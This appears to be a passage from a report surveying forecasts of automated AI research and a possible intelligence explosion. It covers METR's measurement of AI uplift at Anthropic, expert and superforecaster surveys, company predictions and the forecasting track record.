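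The revenue that pays for those inputs has been growing faster too. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. If AI progress speeds up because more revenue buys more chips, the cause is the wider economic loop, and the acceleration could end when investors or chip factories can no longer keep up.

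Todd's figures also show how the growth rate of total revenue can rise even when no company's growth rate does. He says that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 4 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. The combined growth rate then levels off just below tenfold a year.

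Some evidence suggests that AI's contribution at Anthropic is still rising. If ideas get harder to find, as the equation assumes, a one-off uplift in October 2025 would have lost much of its effect a year later, but METR put the pace in October 2026 at about double. METR's estimate also rose when it added the newest models, and staff reported twice the uplift they had reported a few months earlier. Each observation has another possible explanation: AECI may exaggerate the acceleration, the newest models may be unusually good at benchmarks, and the staff may be guessing. Still, one would expect all three observations if each generation of models helped researchers more than the last.

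## Expert surveys and forecasts

METR measured Anthropic's progress up to October 2026. Forecasts cover the period after that, and many that seem to conflict are about different events.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an automated coder, meaning AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The group's later *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses a superhuman AI researcher. A company that had one would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

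In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) estimates the probability that a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement. METR (2025) asked whether AI progress would become three times as fast, regardless of whether humans or AI did the research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that is better than nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in general forecasting contests.

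| Event | Source and date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down |
| Model that trains its successor unaided | Clark, May 2026 | 30% by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Tripled pace of progress before 2029 | METR, August 2025 | Median of 20% among experts, 8% among superforecasters |
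| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Median of 2050 among experts, 2047 among superforecasters, if it arrives by 2100 |

Any of these events could happen without self-sustaining acceleration. The first model to train its own successor might improve on itself only slightly, and progress could triple because companies bought more chips.

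Different definitions don't explain every gap in the table. The AI Futures group gives at least a 35 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, a standard at least as demanding as the Institute's AGI. The Institute's median expert gives an 80 per cent chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039, which works out to roughly a one in five chance by 2039. The experts answered before METR's report on Anthropic came out, but one report is unlikely to close so wide a gap.

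### What would count as a tripling

METR ran its pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. Ten superforecasters and eight people with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI estimated the chance that the growth of effective compute would triple in pace. Effective compute combines growth in training compute with the gains from better algorithms. The pace would count as tripled if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. For example, if it grew tenfold a year in those six years, or a millionfold in total, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

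METR then asked the participants to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely changed, from 20 to 20.5 per cent. The experts in the pilot thought a tripling more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. Part of their disagreement is therefore about how much full automation would speed up progress.

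Eight experts are too few to show much about expert opinion in general. Only one had a doctorate in computer science, and METR saw signs that participants understood the question differently.

The baseline was also fairly slow, because it ended before April 2024, when Epoch AI found that the pace of progress nearly doubled. A company that has doubled its 2024–25 pace, as METR thinks Anthropic has, might already be moving at more than three times the baseline pace. However, index points aren't the same as effective compute, and the question requires two full years of growth at that speed.

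### Interviews with 25 researchers

Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that 23 of 25 AI experts thought automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. For the original study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. They found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics.

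The researchers interviewed gave weaker answers than the press summary suggests. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, and all but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it would follow naturally from automating AI research. Neither response means that a researcher thinks an explosion is likely, and 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they could consider a risk urgent without thinking it probable.

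Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work through steady improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. Kirgis and colleagues' agents later had similar difficulty coming up with ideas.

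### Forecasts from inside the companies

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, bases his forecast mainly on public evidence that AI is getting good at research engineering. For example, the best score on a test of reproducing published results rose from 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. Agents were weaker at fine-tuning small models, scoring 25 to 28 per cent compared with 51 per cent for human researchers. Clark shares his company's view that most progress doesn't need radical new ideas. But he thinks some creativity is necessary, and that AI hasn't yet shown enough for him to expect the event in 2027.

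His two figures imply that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, there is about a 43 per cent chance that it will happen in 2028. If no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, he says he would conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency that people would have to invent something new to fix.

OpenAI has set a target without giving a probability. According to The Indian Express, it aims to have an AI researcher that can make further progress on deep learning and alignment by March 2028. Lermen (2026) records an earlier prediction by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, of an AI research intern by late 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern stage, by its own measurements. It had defined the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would each take a researcher a few days. Reaching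 that stage does little to show whether AI can decide what to research.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) has more than 20 authors, also including Clark and Pachocki. Among the others are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found modern machine learning, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. They wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). They warn that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, and that once AI reaches expert level, one developer could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. If Trammell is right about limits on working in parallel, so many researchers couldn't all contribute usefully at once. The paper says some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028,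 though reaching that capability would not itself be an intelligence explosion.

*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that the pioneers consider an explosion far from certain. Limited compute, difficulties in automating research, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. The pioneers argue for acting now because governments might have no time to respond after an explosion began. They want governments to be able to see how far companies have automated their research, and to have ways of slowing or pausing it. This argument holds even if an explosion is unlikely, as long as it is likely enough to justify preparing.

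### Forecasts that moved after METR's report

The AI Futures group had changed its dates several times before METR's report. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave Eli Lifland's median dates for a superhuman coder, a milestone much like the automated coder, as 2027 by one method and 2028 by another. The first method's 80 per cent interval ran from 2025 to 2039. By December 2025, the group had pushed back its median for full coding automation by three to five years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes the delay mainly to a better model of automated research, and less to new data.

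In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought it would need an 80 per cent time horizon of one year, not three. Since he estimated that horizons were doubling every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed little.

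From METR's report of 5 November, Kokotajlo and his co-authors calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had implied less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November. At that time, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. Five days after METR's report, he and his co-authors all thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

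Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Extrapolating Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028, and extrapolating the company's figures for automated work gives late 2027. The February date comes from keeping only the runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate, so any error in that estimate affects the date. Most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm one another.

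People can reasonably disagree about how much a surprising measurement should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4 per cent chance to an acceleration this large, and METR's methods would produce such a result 80 per cent of the time if the acceleration were real and 15 per cent of the time if the true figure were much lower. The forecaster should then raise the probability to only about 18 per cent. A forecaster who decides that the original 4 per cent came from a faulty model has reason to raise it much more, and the AI Futures group is now looking for the fault in its model.

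Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should get shorter but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He thinks some people are overreacting and many should have changed their minds months earlier. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

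OpenAI published its own research later in November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using richer data than METR could publish, found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a metric similar to METR's main one. This is a reason not to extend METR's finding about Anthropic to the whole industry, though it doesn't refute that finding.

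### The forecasting record

Forecasters who follow AI closely have recently been too cautious about coding and benchmarks. Cotra's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) describes forecasts she had made only a month earlier for software engineering in 2026 as much too conservative. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* acknowledges a larger error. The 50 per cent time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check was around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, rather than about four times as long, as expected. On randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies, it was two or three times shorter than on METR's. A forecaster can therefore greatly underestimate AI systems on one kind of work while overestimating the same systems on another.

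The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a broader panel that includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy experts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is also substantially underestimating progress. Experts don't always forecast earlier dates than superforecasters. Asked when AI would succeed on 80 per cent of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, the experts gave a median of 2030 and the superforecasters 2028.

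The AI 2027 scenario, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, a change predicted to take 12 months would take about 18.5 months.

The measures behind that average differed widely. A discussion on the blog Second Thoughts notes that, by the group's estimate, uplift from AI was only 17 per cent of its predicted level. AI companies' revenue was 80 per cent of its predicted level and later exceeded the prediction. The early shortfall in uplift was serious because the scenario relies on AI speeding up AI research. By November, the group calculated that acceleration at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario, while Naam argued that AI's performance on real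 work was falling further behind the scenario every month.

### Inside knowledge, money and selection

Company researchers see unreleased models and experiments that outsiders don't. One told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. But the companies depend on investors, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when METR's report appeared. A company looks more valuable if investors expect its AI to do its research soon. Such predictions can also invite regulation, and Clark calls his own view reluctant, so commercial interest doesn't necessarily explain every early forecast.

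The gap between company and academic opinion partly reflects who works where and what their colleagues reward. People who expect fast progress are more likely to join the leading companies, where managers encourage them to discuss it. Some interviewees said that in universities, talking about an intelligence explosion can damage a researcher's reputation.

None of METR's staff held Anthropic shares at the time of the report, but METR needs the companies' permission to see their data. According to Mother Jones, one of the report's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR's rules would now require someone in that position to withdraw.

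The forecasters also rely on one another. Clark cites Cotra's expectations about time horizons. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's response to METR's report, and their group says METR's report is the biggest single reason for the group's new dates. When they all shorten their forecasts in the same week, the changes are much closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

Outsiders can check a dated prediction if the forecaster has defined the event. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls it unlikely to come true. It also says the prediction would have been better if it were more precise and included intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.
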